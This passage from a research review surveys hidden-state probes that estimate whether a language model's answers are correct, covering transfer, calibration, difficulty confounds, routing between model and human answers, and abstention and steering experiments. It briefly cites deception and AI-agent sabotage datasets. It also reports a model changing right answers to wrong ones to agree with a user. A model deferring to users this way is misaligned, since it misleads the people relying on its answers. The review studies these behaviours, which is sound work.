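The simple inputs in the first three rows did best on familiar data. They needed few labels, since most of the improvement came with the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. They also did well on a new dataset of the same type. A new answer type removed most of their advantage, and the final layer's score fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

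Averaging over all layers did somewhat better than using the final layer after a change of answer type. This is consistent with ProbeDrift, but the two methods also used different tokens, and the comparison didn't include a middle layer alone.

Internal variance held up best. Its three numbers measure how much the layers' states differ in direction, how widely they spread, and how uncertain the model is about the next token. A probe given only three numbers can't learn much about the details of one dataset. However, the first two numbers can be unreliable. When probes were given only one of them, those trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. The ranking of the inputs also changed a good deal with Gemma-3-12B, so internal variance isn't a safe general choice.

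The weak result for token probability does not necessarily contradict ProbeDrift, because the two studies measure different things. Srey and colleagues average the token probabilities, while sequence probability multiplies them and so gives longer answers lower scores. On SciQ, Stacey and colleagues got a PRR of 0.58 for Llama from sequence probability, but 0.20 after correcting for length. On TriviaQA, both versions scored 0.69. This suggests that on some datasets the length of an answer helps to identify errors, and averaging removes that information.

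Srey and colleagues found that probes generally did worse when they asked the model for one sentence of reasoning before a multiple-choice answer than when it answered directly, although the model's accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. On mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance.

Their last experiment had somewhat promising results for long answers. They split long texts about people, books, cities and other topics into single factual claims and scored each claim. For Qwen3-8B, a final-layer probe trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set, but averaged only 0.62 on eight other sets. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which needs no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight. With right-or-wrong labels, that corresponds to a PRR of 0.36, much better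 than the near-zero results that ProbeDrift reports for token probabilities on whole answers. The labels for the eight sets are less reliable, though, because the judge model had no reference text to check the claims against.

### Whether linear probes transfer worse

The two studies draw different conclusions about linear probes. Srey and colleagues recommend them because larger probes generally did worse on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust than other designs. Most of the disagreement disappears once the training method is taken into account:

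| Probe on middle-layer states | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution on compressed states | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

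These PRR figures from ProbeDrift are averages over Llama and Gemma. A linear probe trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, transferred about as well as SAPLMA. Solving directly for the weights with the smallest squared error produced a probe that transferred much worse. With only 1,800 examples, an exact solution probably fits too many chance patterns. Penalising large weights or compressing the states improved the results, which supports this explanation. Srey and colleagues used gradient descent and stopped training when performance on held-out data no longer improved, so their probes are of the kind that transferred better.

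A smaller disagreement is that extra layers in the probe did no harm in ProbeDrift but usually hurt transfer in the other study. The two studies used different inputs, datasets and measures, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

### From French to other languages

A change of language is another kind of distribution shift. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on the same questions in five other languages. The probe takes a weighted average of the states from all layers and learns the weights during training.

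For Qwen3-8B on MKQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the AUROC from the last answer token was 0.82 in French, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. The AUROC fell roughly with distance from French, though it was higher for Russian than one might expect. A probe trained on Japanese answers would have scored 0.23 higher on Japanese.

The learned weights for the last answer token were larger for middle layers than for early ones. This alone is weak evidence that the middle layers matter more, because a probe with equal weights for every layer did about as well. Kyriakou and colleagues ran a better test by removing layers, and found that the probe got worse without the middle ones, whether its weights were learned or equal. Removing later layers sometimes improved its performance on new languages, perhaps because those layers contain more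 information specific to French.

Calibration followed a different pattern. Kyriakou and colleagues link this pattern to differences in the model's accuracy between languages, since a probe trained where 27% of answers are right will tend to give scores that suit that rate. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. On their second dataset, Qwen3-8B got 27% of the French questions right and 22% of the Russian ones, while the probe's ECE rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian. A five-point difference in accuracy seems much too small to cause that increase.

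Length-corrected sequence probability again ranked answers well. On MKQA its AUROC was 0.81 in both Spanish and Japanese, nearly as good as the probe's in Spanish and far better in Japanese. But it was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.61 in Spanish compared with 0.20 for the probe.

### Pooling and calibration in forecasting

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, pooling the hidden states across the prompt and reasoning tokens in three ways. Mean pooling takes a plain average, attention pooling takes an average with learned token weights, and covariance pooling records how pairs of learned features vary together across tokens.

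Discrimination was best in layers 19 to 24, somewhat past the middle of the model. Covariance pooling ranked forecasts about as well, as measured by AUROC, as attention pooling, whose scores were consistently too high, but it was much better calibrated. The researchers therefore chose covariance pooling at layer 21 for the probe that was better calibrated than verbalised confidence.

The probe stayed better calibrated than verbalised confidence on two unfamiliar sets of news questions. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, against 0.089 for verbalised confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, against 0.178.

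In a separate test on mathematics, a probe did much better than token probabilities on unfamiliar data, the opposite of ProbeDrift's result for short answers. The researchers trained the probe on a standard set of problems and tested it on 580 solutions to harder competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, a layer-18 probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for confidence based on the token probabilities of the whole response. The results may differ from ProbeDrift's because the new problems were still mathematics, so the shift was fairly mild, and because the responses contained long reasoning, where the probabilities of many routine tokens can obscure those of the few that matter.

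## Testing the score against correct and incorrect answers

A probe gets a high AUROC when it usually gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones, regardless of what information it uses. It may have learned to detect errors, or only that hard questions, long answers or certain topics are associated with wrong answers. These shortcuts often work on new questions too, so a good result on held-out data doesn't rule them out.

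### A high AUROC from difficulty alone

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe that detects only how hard a question is gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0.1. There are ten correct and ten incorrect answers, which make 100 pairs:

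| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong |

With ties counting half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those scored 0.1. But answers to the same question always get the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the scores can't help find the one wrong answer to the easy question.

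Topics can have the same effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on several datasets. The model was right on 76.9% of 511 questions about whether a household robot should carry out a task, but on only 7.9% of 240 factual questions from a set designed for web search. A score that identified only which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the two sets combined. One remedy is to calculate AUROC within each dataset and average the results, as Shi and colleagues do in one of their analyses.

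### Controls for other explanations

The minimum precaution is to hold out whole questions, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes failing to do this in earlier work on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin had built several examples from each item and split them at random, so examples from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results.

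Sharing problems between the training and test sets doesn't always inflate the results much. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared a split by problem with a split by individual solution, in which 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with the training set. The overlap raised the probe's AUROC only from 0.814 to 0.817 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.809 to 0.817 for Qwen3-8B. Holding out questions doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, since a probe can learn what hard questions look like and recognise new ones.

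Another control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. Its performance should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something in the procedure is improving the results without any real information about correctness. Kirin used this control on a probe that picks the best answer from a group, where chance is 28%. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin has not found out why. The shuffled result is therefore a better baseline than chance. At layer 8, on the first of the four passes, the probe trained on real labels scored 40%, only six points above the shuffled result.

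Shuffling across the whole dataset also destroys the link between difficulty and correctness, so it can't show whether a probe depends on difficulty. Shuffling only among the answers to each question would preserve that link. In the example above, the easy question would still have nine "correct" labels, and a probe that detects difficulty would still do well.

Researchers can train a baseline on length, token probability and difficulty, then check whether adding hidden states improves it. Kirin at first compressed these features and the hidden states together before training the combined probe. Because the hidden states contributed 24,576 numbers and there were only a few other features, those other features kept about 0.01% of the weight, and the combined probe effectively used only the hidden states. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards.

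Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is the most direct way to control for difficulty. As the earlier TriviaQA results for Qwen3-14B showed, a probe's AUROC can be much lower within questions than across them. The main drawback is a smaller sample, because only questions with both right and wrong answers can be used.

Two answers to the same question can still differ in length or style. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reduces these differences by making small edits to computer programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so that some versions pass their tests and others fail. The paper mainly studies diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence. For one of these, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.670 on one set of edited programs and 0.692 on another, which style alone is unlikely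 to explain.

The probe was not clearly better than the model's own token probabilities. On programs that DiffuCoder wrote itself, the probe's AUROC within problems was 0.842, against 0.838 for a score based on the entropy of the token probabilities. Only 19 problems had both passing and failing attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored 0.677 and the program's log-probability scored 0.703. These comparisons slightly favour the probe, because Miglani and colleagues chose its layer using the same scores they reported.

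### Comparing answers to the same question in a looped model

Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT on logic puzzles that state some facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The main probe used hidden states from the puzzle and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded cases where the model had stated an answer by then. The probe therefore makes a forecast instead of scoring a finished answer, but the same controls apply to both.

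The probe initially had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the puzzle's length and the number of steps in the proof. The table shows the results on held-out puzzles.

| Input | AUROC across puzzles | Correct answer scored higher, same puzzle |
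|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and puzzle features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across puzzles, the hidden states did no better than the baseline. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement could be zero. Within puzzles, the hidden states did clearly better than the baseline, which was close to chance. Their 74% comes from only 73 pairs, but its interval, from 64% to 83%, is well above 50%.

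So the probe had detected more than difficulty, but it may not have detected errors themselves. In 78% of all 237 pairs in the new set, the correct answer came later in the text than the incorrect one. The probe ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time when the incorrect answer came first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. It may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon. Those signs were also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word counts in the puzzle and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

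The result within puzzles also has limited support elsewhere. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and 57% of 102 pairs for a related version of the model. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

Kirin also tested a probe on nearly all of the model's reasoning, up to the line that gives the final answer. This test is closer to an ordinary scoring pass. On 680 puzzles, adding the hidden states to a baseline that included difficulty raised the AUROC by 0.106. On 599 new puzzles, the improvement was only 0.032, and the interval included zero.

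Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question can't test the score on mistakes the model makes every time. If the model says "John Adams" ten times out of ten, there is no correct answer to compare with, and the question drops out of the test. Kirin partly filled this gap by testing logic-puzzle answers that matched every other readable answer to the same puzzle. Among these, the 48-token probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. This suggests that its score doesn't depend entirely on consistency, although only 36 of the 1,855 answers were wrong, and the comparison is across puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the separation.

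### Which errors get high scores

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tested a probe on a much larger scale, with 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models. The probe is a small transformer that uses the states from layers 23 and 24 at each step of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one, using only eleven features of the written solution, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

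Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided to require a lead of at least 0.05 over the best baseline. The probe led by about 0.035 for both models, which is too much to be chance but less than they required. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe did contain information the baseline lacked. When the researchers removed the part of the probe's score that they could predict from length, difficulty and three other variables, its AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger.

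The researchers also divided the wrong solutions into three types by restarting the model from several points in each one and counting how often it then reached the right answer. In a "capability gap", the model almost never succeeded, even from the beginning. In a "near miss", it still had a reasonable chance of succeeding from the last point tested. In the remaining solutions, it could succeed from early points but had little chance from later ones. The table shows how often the probe missed each type by giving a wrong solution a score of at least 0.5.

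| Type of wrong solution | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Hopeless from partway through | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe failed to detect near misses much less often than the other two types, which it missed at about the same rate. Capability gaps resemble consistent mistakes because another attempt is unlikely to fix them, but a model that always fails may still give different wrong answers.

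A probe can have these miss rates and still be very well calibrated. The probe's ECE was 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger, yet across all three types it missed about 78% of the larger model's errors. Only about 17% of that model's solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe should score most of them well above 0.5. If 100 solutions each score 0.8 and 20 are wrong, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.5 misses all 20 errors. A higher cut-off would catch more errors but would also reject more correct solutions.

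The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the difference between the types of error. For the 8B model, a solution that became hopeless partway through scored higher than a near miss in 76% of comparisons. The researchers then trained another probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates from the restarts as labels for wrong solutions, and the figure fell to 40%. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the drop.

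The results are harder to interpret because, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state that was supposed to represent the final step came from an earlier step. A probe that used the correct positions might do better.

### Deciding which answers to show

A score that reflects a question's difficulty helps a system decide when to withhold an answer, because answers to hard questions are more often wrong. But difficulty is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't help a system choose among them.

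Kirin's results fit this distinction. When the system accepted only the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% of the accepted answers were right if the scores came from the probe on nearly complete reasoning, compared with 88.4% if they came only from features such as length and token probability. Out of 614 test answers, the system accepted about 32 wrong ones with the probe and 50 without it. A probe showed no clear advantage over simple features in choosing one of four finished answers. On 39 puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times and a selector based on simple features did so 35 times, against 23 expected by chance. Most of these sets included an answer that never reached a readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough to pick a right one. On 32 sets without such answers, the probe succeeded 27 times and the simple selector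 24, a difference too small to settle which is better.

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at the bank Capital One. Llama-3.1-8B uses the bank's internal documents to answer questions from customer support staff. The system then runs the question, documents and finished answer through the model again. A small recurrent network processes the hidden states of the answer's tokens in order and produces a score. If the score is too low, the system doesn't show the answer. Experts at the bank provided the training labels by checking whether answers were correct.

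The score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. The AUROC was 0.741 without an extra training term that penalises the gap between the network's average confidence and its accuracy. The comparison has no baseline for topic or answer length, so the probe may have partly learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong. Such a probe would still be useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

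The table converts the reported percentages into approximate numbers for 1,000 answers.

| Setting | Correct answers shown | Errors shown | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Layer 32, cut-off 0.1 | 805 | 51 | 95 |
| Layer 32, cut-off 0.5 | 666 | 35 | 234 |
| Layer 16 | 666 | 21 | 234 |

With the final layer (layer 32) and a cut-off of 0.5, the system withholds about 30% of all answers and removes about 65% of the errors. Withholding 30% of answers at random would remove only about 30% of the errors. A cut-off of 0.1 removes about half the errors. Raising it to 0.5 removes 16 more errors but withholds roughly 139 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if showing an error is at least about nine times as bad as withholding a correct answer. Huang and colleagues argue that errors are much more costly in finance, so the higher cut-off may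 well be worthwhile there.

Layer 16 did slightly better than the final layer, with 97% of the displayed answers correct instead of 95%. Stopping the pass at layer 16 also cut the average time for a score from 221 to 139 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the system didn't need the final layer, but weak evidence that layer 16 is more accurate, because the accuracy difference is reported without a margin of error and the data is private.

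### Calibration and choosing between a model and a person

People can also use a confidence score to choose between a model's answer and a person's. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety, such as detecting deception. People and models made different mistakes, so always picking the better of the two answers would have been much more accurate than relying on either alone.

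The table compares a linear probe and a small neural network (MLP), both trained on the hidden state of the last answer token at the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, with scores based on the model's output, before and after Platt scaling. Sampling frequency is a form of sampling consistency.

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
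| MLP probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |

Before Platt scaling, the probes were about as well calibrated as sampling frequency and better calibrated than verbalised confidence. After scaling, the linear probe had the worst ECE of the six scores compared but still had the best Brier score. Since the Brier score also reflects discrimination, the linear probe probably ranked answers better than the others. The next best Brier score, 0.187, was only slightly worse.

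Platt scaling can improve calibration without helping to identify more errors, because it changes the scores but not their order. A system that rejects the 30% of answers with the lowest scores will reject the same answers before and after scaling.

Good calibration on a mixture of datasets can also hide poor calibration on each one. Suppose every answer in two equally large datasets gets a score of 0.6, and the model is right 90% of the time on one dataset and 30% on the other. The scores match the overall accuracy of 60% but are off by 0.3 on each dataset. Shi and colleagues found this problem with output-based scores for three commercial models. After recalibration, the ECE was 0.04 to 0.09 on the combined data but 0.14 to 0.18 within datasets.

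Recalibration does matter when a system compares a model's score with a person's confidence, because the comparison depends on the actual numbers. The comparison can still go wrong after recalibration. On two datasets, the MLP probe's scores after Platt scaling were always lower than the people's confidence, so the system always chose the human answer.

The next table shows the accuracy of choosing with the recalibrated linear probe. The human answer is the most common one among three people.

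| Dataset | Model alone | People alone | Choice using the linear probe | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune (preferred chatbot replies) | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| Liar's Bench (deception) | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning) | 40.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| FACTS (factual questions) | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Diff-Aware (bias) | 48.3% | 37.9% | 46.6% | 65.5% |
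| SafeAgentBench (robot tasks) | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

The probe beat both the model and the people only on Attune, by about nine answers out of 412, and on Liar's Bench, by about three out of 371. An eighth dataset, CulturalBench, had no calibrated probe scores, so the system always used the model's answer and the result doesn't test the probe.

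The paper's best-known routing result covers 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and answer source. It doesn't involve probes either, since all the scores are based on the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen on the test data, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the model or the people, whichever was more accurate. Shi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict directly whether to use the human answer, but it used only the question, before the model had answered.

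On one group of 80 questions, the linear probe found most of the model's errors but did not improve on the human answers. People alone answered 59 correctly. The probe led the system to choose the human answer on 21 of the 23 questions where the people were right and the model was wrong. But the system also chose the human answer on four of the five questions where only the model was right, so it finished with 58 correct answers.

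## Testing the score against what the model does

Researchers can also test a probe's confidence score against the model's own behaviour, which is called behavioural validation. If the score reflects how sure the model is, it should predict whether the model withholds its answer when the prompt permits that, keeps it when a user asks again, hands the question to someone else, or states high confidence in it. The test counts only if researchers didn't train the probe on the action it is predicting, since otherwise a good prediction shows little more than that the training worked.

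### Right or wrong, kept or changed

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and a user then asks it to reconsider each one.

| First answer | Model keeps it | Model changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 |

A score that perfectly predicts correctness gives 1 to the 70 right answers and 0 to the 30 wrong ones. A score that perfectly predicts whether the model keeps its answer gives 1 to the 80 answers it keeps and 0 to the 20 it changes. The two scores differ only on the 20 wrong answers the model keeps and the 10 right answers it changes.

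The two targets agree on the other 70 answers, so a perfect score for either one also predicts the other better than chance. The perfect correctness score predicts whether the model keeps its answer with an AUROC of 0.625, and the perfect keeping score predicts correctness with an AUROC of about 0.60. A modest AUROC for either target therefore doesn't show which of the two a probe has learned. The 20 wrong answers that the model keeps are the most informative, and in practice the most dangerous. A score that tracks the model's commitment will be high for them, much like a score trained on sampling consistency.

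### A frozen probe in a second turn

Tran tracked a probe's score across two turns of a conversation. For each model and dataset, Tran trained the probe, a logistic regression, to predict whether the model's first answer was right from the final-layer hidden states averaged over that answer's tokens. Tran then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the answer the model gave after the user's second message.

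In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 questions from TriviaQA and got 119 right at first. When the user only asked again, the model stayed right on 114 of these and corrected none of its 81 wrong answers. It repeated 67 of the wrong answers and changed the other 14 to different wrong ones. The table shows the average change in each confidence measure after four kinds of message.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Verbalised confidence | Length-corrected sequence probability | Probe | P(True) |
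|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the answer | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Proposes a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Gives the correct answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Separating the probe's results by outcome shows a clearer pattern than the averages do. After the user asked again, the score rose by 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong, while P(True) rose by only 0.01 on them. When the user gave the correct answer, the score rose by 0.64 on the answers that the model corrected, but also by 0.27 on 16 that it still got wrong. Tran concludes that on this model the score follows the model's current answer, whether or not that answer is true, and calls the score a "persistence readout".

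These figures are too large because the probe was scoring the same questions it had been trained on. It separated right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, so the wrong ones started with scores near 0 that could hardly fall. Tran therefore retrained the probe in five rounds, each time scoring only questions left out of the training. On Qwen2.5-7B's persistent errors, the score then rose by 0.321 when the user asked again (95% interval 0.255 to 0.389) and by 0.324 when the user agreed.

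Llama-3-8B showed smaller rises of 0.201 and 0.119. Four other models did not reproduce the result. The rise was close to zero for Qwen2-7B, and the score fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. Before Tran held out questions, the score had risen in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, so holding them out changed the conclusion for most of the models. The held-out probes still ranked first answers by correctness on every model, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85.

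Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the score may not measure "persistence" well. With the original probe, it rose by 0.397 on wrong answers that the model repeated and by 0.318 on those it replaced with other wrong answers. A score that measured whether the model keeps its answer should separate these groups more clearly, although 14 replaced answers are too few to be sure.

Distribution shift could also produce much of the pattern. Tran trained the probe on first-turn hidden states, and second-turn states come after a longer conversation. If the probe discriminates less well on second-turn states, low scores will tend to rise and high scores will tend to fall. Wrong answers start with low scores, so their scores would rise whatever the model did. Tran's control using shuffled labels doesn't rule this out. None of the probes trained on those labels produced as large a rise on Qwen2.5-7B, but they give wrong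 answers a mixture of high and low starting scores, so the rises and falls would largely cancel. Tran has stronger evidence from a probe retrained on second-turn states, which also gave a rise.

Either explanation fits the loss of discrimination after the user proposed a wrong answer:

| Measure | AUROC for correctness, first answer | AUROC for correctness, second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
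| Length-corrected sequence probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe, held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True), the probe and sequence probability were about equally good on the first answers, but only P(True) stayed good after the challenge.

### When two kinds of behaviour disagree

A score that predicts what the model will do is stronger evidence than one that rises when the model keeps its answer. Tran's more direct tests of prediction mostly failed. In a plan written before the experiment, Tran expected the frozen probe to beat verbalised confidence at predicting which answers would be right after a misleading challenge. The probe's advantage was 0.06, and the interval included zero. In a later test, the user gave three models the correct answer to questions they had got wrong twice. The probe's score did not reliably predict which wrong answers the models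 would keep, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.49 for Mistral-7B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B.

The 81 persistent errors also show that the model can keep giving an answer that it would withhold if allowed to abstain. Further requests to answer again had corrected only three of these errors by the tenth turn, and a fresh conversation corrected none. But when the third message let the model abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of them, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed right. The probe's score had risen for nearly all of these errors, which would count as a success if the score were tested against re-asking but might count as a failure if it were tested against abstention.

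The choice of message also determines how much there is to predict. Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed mostly because the user's message contained another answer. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors when the user stated the correct answer without saying that the model was wrong, and it changed 77 right answers to wrong ones when the user stated a wrong answer. After such messages, a score mainly has to predict whether the model will copy the user. The message "I think that's wrong" is a better test because it offers no answer to copy, and the model still changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones.

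### Answers the model withholds

Models sometimes say "I don't know" without an invitation, and Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that a correctness probe partly anticipates this. Their probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. They average the states for questions the model gets right (μ₁) and for those it gets wrong (μ₀), and the score is the position of a new state h along the line between the averages:

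score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀.

The six models tested had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on other TriviaQA questions, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Some of the models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. The confidence scores for these replies were lower than for incorrect answers.

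Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" replies as incorrect when training the probe, so the link between its score and these replies is weaker behavioural validation than it appears. The labels did not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, but if half of the incorrect group were refusals, they would contribute half the weight in that group's mean, μ₀. The probe would then point partly towards questions that the model declines to answer. Training the probe without those replies and then checking how it scores them would be a cleaner test.

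Some wrong answers get high scores, so the probe doesn't simply detect errors. Mistral-7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and this answer had one of the highest scores among the model's wrong answers. The model had approximate information about when Milne lived, which may have been enough for a high score.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested withholding more systematically. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without knowing that a further decision would follow. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the same score predicted the decision and the correctness of the answer:

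gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Verbalised confidence was a better guide to what the model would do than to whether it was right, with an average gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The average gap was close to zero for confidence based on token probabilities.

Stated confidence can predict withholding better than it predicts correctness even if it is only an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer whose stated confidence is below 60%, stated confidence predicts withholding perfectly, however noisy it is as an estimate of whether the answer is right. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted withholding, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC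 for correctness was 0.49, about chance. This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of correctness, provided that token-based confidence captures most of the information about correctness in stated confidence. That assumption is reasonable because token-based confidence was the stronger predictor of correctness in these models.

The difference was larger in hidden states. For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained two linear probes on the state immediately after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned withholding. The probe trained on correctness had an AUROC of about 0.66, while the probe trained on the model's later decision whether to withhold the answer reached about 0.94. The two probes' directions were roughly orthogonal. The decision probe's high AUROC shows that the state contains a strong signal of whether the model will commit to its answer, and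 a correctness probe could pick up some of that signal if the model tends to commit to right answers. But the 0.94 is for a probe trained on the decision, so validating the correctness probe would require its own AUROC for predicting the decision.

### Changing the hidden states

All of this evidence is correlational. A score could predict withholding because the hidden state it reads affects the decision, or because obscure questions cause both a low score and a refusal. Steering can help separate these explanations. Researchers add a vector v to the hidden state h during a forward pass,

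h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether confidence correlates with abstention. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and was later given them again with a fifth option to abstain, which it chose for 56.6% of them. Token-based confidence from the first run predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant sources, or the question's wording and topic. Adding verbalised confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, although it was worse than token-based confidence at separating right from wrong answers.

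They then steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. They took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an option, and subtracted the low group's average from the high group's. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence.

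Accuracy among the answered questions was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high one. Of the 500 test questions, the model got about 99 right and 68 wrong at the low extreme, and about 250 right and 215 wrong at the high extreme. Roughly half of the extra answers were right, so the answers the model had been withholding were only a little less accurate than those it gave at the low extreme.

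This experiment shows that changing a hidden state can change a decision to abstain. It says much less about a correctness probe, because correctness played no part in building the vector. All 50 answers behind it were right. Kumaran and colleagues ranked answers by

m = (highest confidence in any of the four answers) − (confidence in abstaining),

with both terms taken from the model's token probabilities. The low group therefore already leaned towards abstaining, with an average probability of 0.27 for that option, against 0.12 in the high group. A vector built this way may partly represent "choose the abstain option" in this particular format, and it would be surprising if adding or subtracting it had no effect on abstention.

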